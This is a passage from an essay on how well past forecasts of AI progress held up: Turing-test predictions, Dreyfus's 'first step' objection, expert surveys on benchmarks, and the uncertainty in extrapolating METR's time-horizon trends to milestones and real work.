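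The supply of recordings explains that pattern better. People have put an enormous amount of writing online, and a chat log contains everything the interrogator in a typed test will see, so training a model to continue such logs also trains it for the test. Photographs work in the same way. But a video of someone folding a shirt shows only how the hands move, and leaves out how hard the fingers press, when the cloth starts to slip and how the person corrects for it.

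Robots have to collect most of that missing information by touching things, and they need a great deal of it. One person would take more than half a million years to read Llama's training text. If Tesla's planned programme had 20,000 robots practising every day, they would need at least 25 years to gain half a million robot-years of experience. The comparison is rough, because a day of handling objects may teach a robot more than a day's reading teaches a model. Robots can also learn from simulations and video. But faster chips don't speed up physical practice, so the growth in computing that Kurzweil relied on helps much less here.

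The availability of recordings doesn't fully explain the missed dates either. Recorded speech is plentiful, but listeners rated the live voice systems of 2025 as human no more than 31% of the time. Those systems had to respond in real time with the right rhythm and emotion, and much of the speech available for training is of people reading aloud or performing rather than chatting with friends.

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher Kurzweil hoped a machine would fool, objected more generally to forecasting from early progress. He said researchers would get a program to do something simple, call it a first step and assume that more steps of the same kind would lead to human intelligence. Dreyfus compared them to someone who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. He credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming this the fallacy of the first step. Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus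 the most substantive of the early critics and guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time.

The objection was right about scripted chatbots. Programmers improved on ELIZA for almost fifty years by adding replies and tricks, and Eugene Goostman was close to the limit of what that approach could do. The objection also fits the robots and problem-solving programs of the 1960s. Muehlhauser quotes the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who recalled that the early demonstrations at MIT "turned out to be just that", because the methods failed on larger problems.

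Dreyfus's objection fits language models less well. In 2019 GPT-2 could barely write a coherent paragraph, as Second Thoughts recalls in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Six years later, interrogators were choosing GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human. Developers had added further training and changed a good deal in between, but both models learned mainly by predicting the next fragment of text. That first step did lead to a machine that could pass for human, at least in a short conversation.

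The objection applies equally to every first step, including those that work. It is more useful to ask how a method's failures change as people put more resources into it. With ELIZA's descendants, each new reply fixed one failure and left countless others. As language models grew, whole classes of failure became rarer without anybody writing a fix for each one. Forecasters could have noticed that difference by about 2020, but they could not have used it to predict how a model would do in two hours of conversation with an expert, which may depend on the bodily know-how that Dreyfus, like Kapor, thought machines lacked.

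### Forecasts that were too cautious

Progress can also be faster than forecast, so the missed dates don't justify always expecting machines to arrive late. In text conversation, models improved faster than Metaculus forecasters expected. Segersven and Henttonen likewise predicted that Finnish judges would spot the machine, but it did as well as the human.

Experts have also been too cautious about tests with numerical scores. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a set of tough programming problems called LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

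The jump was less dramatic than the percentages make it look. According to a note under the institute's post, the set contained only 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had, between them, already solved three of those five, if the note has the overlap right. Even so, the improvement took a few weeks, when experts had allowed five years for it.

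The institute found the same bias in older forecasts. In 2022 it gathered 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) for a tournament about long-term risks. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the experts were about as accurate overall as the superforecasters on the 38 near-term questions, covering AI and other subjects, that had been settled by mid-2025. Because these forecasts could be checked against real outcomes, the result gives some support to Armstrong and Sotala's suspicion that expertise adds little.

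Forecasts over a single year have been better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts in a survey for 2025 were about right on two demanding benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Based on the reasons people gave, Epoch AI suggests that many relied on a feeling that the benchmark was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Extrapolation would have helped them in this case.

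These results come from programming, mathematics and hacking challenges, which have answers that a computer can check. Developers can therefore train models on huge numbers of similar problems and reward the right answers. Experts who underestimated progress on these tests may still be right, or even too optimistic, about progress on work that can't be scored automatically.

### Extending a series and jumping to a milestone

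The best-known measured trend in AI comes from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates models. Its researchers collect software tasks and estimate how long each would take a skilled person, in some cases by timing people. They have a model attempt the tasks and fit a curve relating its success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a person an hour.

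Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the rate depends on where the series starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The best model in that update, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Extending the three trends two years from that point gives very different results.

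| Models counted since | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold | 1,600 hours |

The lowest forecast is less than two working weeks, and the highest is about forty. The two would differ by a factor of only 2.2 after six months, but by a factor of 23 after two years. All three forecasts use good measurements of the same quantity. A forecaster who simply picks the fastest or slowest trend has made a large assumption without stating it.

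It is hard to choose between the faster and slower trends from the data. The faster trend began as a fit to only six data points, according to the blog post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, whose author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made progress look faster. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest.

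Part of the speed-up may come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes. A trend measured from that year starts in the easier range, so it could overstate future growth.

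Some corrections matter much less than the choice of trend. METR later fixed a mistake in its statistical model that had inflated recent horizons. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the reduction at up to 20%. The formula for a guessed requirement implies that a 20% cut delays reaching any given horizon by about one month on the fast trend and two months on the slow one.

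Cotra made this choice carefully, and her forecast still soon looked too low. In early 2026 she forecast the longest horizon any model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 because progress might have sped up. Only a month later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, some ten weeks after a model with a horizon of five.

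But one new model isn't enough to tell which trend is right. Over those ten weeks, the slow trend would have raised a 320-minute horizon to about 7 hours and the fast one to nearly 10. The estimate of 12 hours is above both, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks available, so METR had few left for measuring the model's limit.

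Forecasters can also err by expecting a break from the trend. Before GPT-5 came out, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. METR estimated at the time that GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than in the past but without any very large jumps. Later, however, extending the older trend would have been too cautious. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), reports METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

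These forecasters were all arguing about a quantity that somebody measures. Using that quantity to predict an unmeasured milestone is much riskier. Second Thoughts gives the example of speech recognition, where someone in 2013 could have extended the trend in scores for another two years but could not have used it to foresee the rise in reading comprehension after 2016. By 2018 language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks, so the scores did not measure what people took them to mean.

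Readers make the same jump with METR's figures. The horizon measures how much human work a task represents. One of the original researchers stresses in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that it is not how long an AI can work independently. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) that it covers only software and requires only 50% success. A model with a 16-hour horizon may still be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly.

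Companies have begun to publish figures on how models perform in real work, which can fall far short of forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based forecasts implied tasks 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist could be up to ten times faster. Even after adjusting for the full factor of ten, the forecast task lengths would still be three or four times too long.

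AI agents are getting better at real work too, though unevenly. By OpenAI's own estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A forecaster who extended the average would be wrong about both kinds of work.

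METR is trying to measure some of what its original tasks left out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the series in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new tasks are longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some progress was still exponential, but METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

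A long Turing test is even less like METR's tasks than real work is. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges between the tasks and real work. A computer can score the tasks automatically, they involve no other agents, and few of them punish a mistake. In a two-hour interview, an expert tries to expose the machine, a person decides the score, and one bad answer may be enough to lose. Time horizons could therefore double several more times without showing whether a machine would pass.
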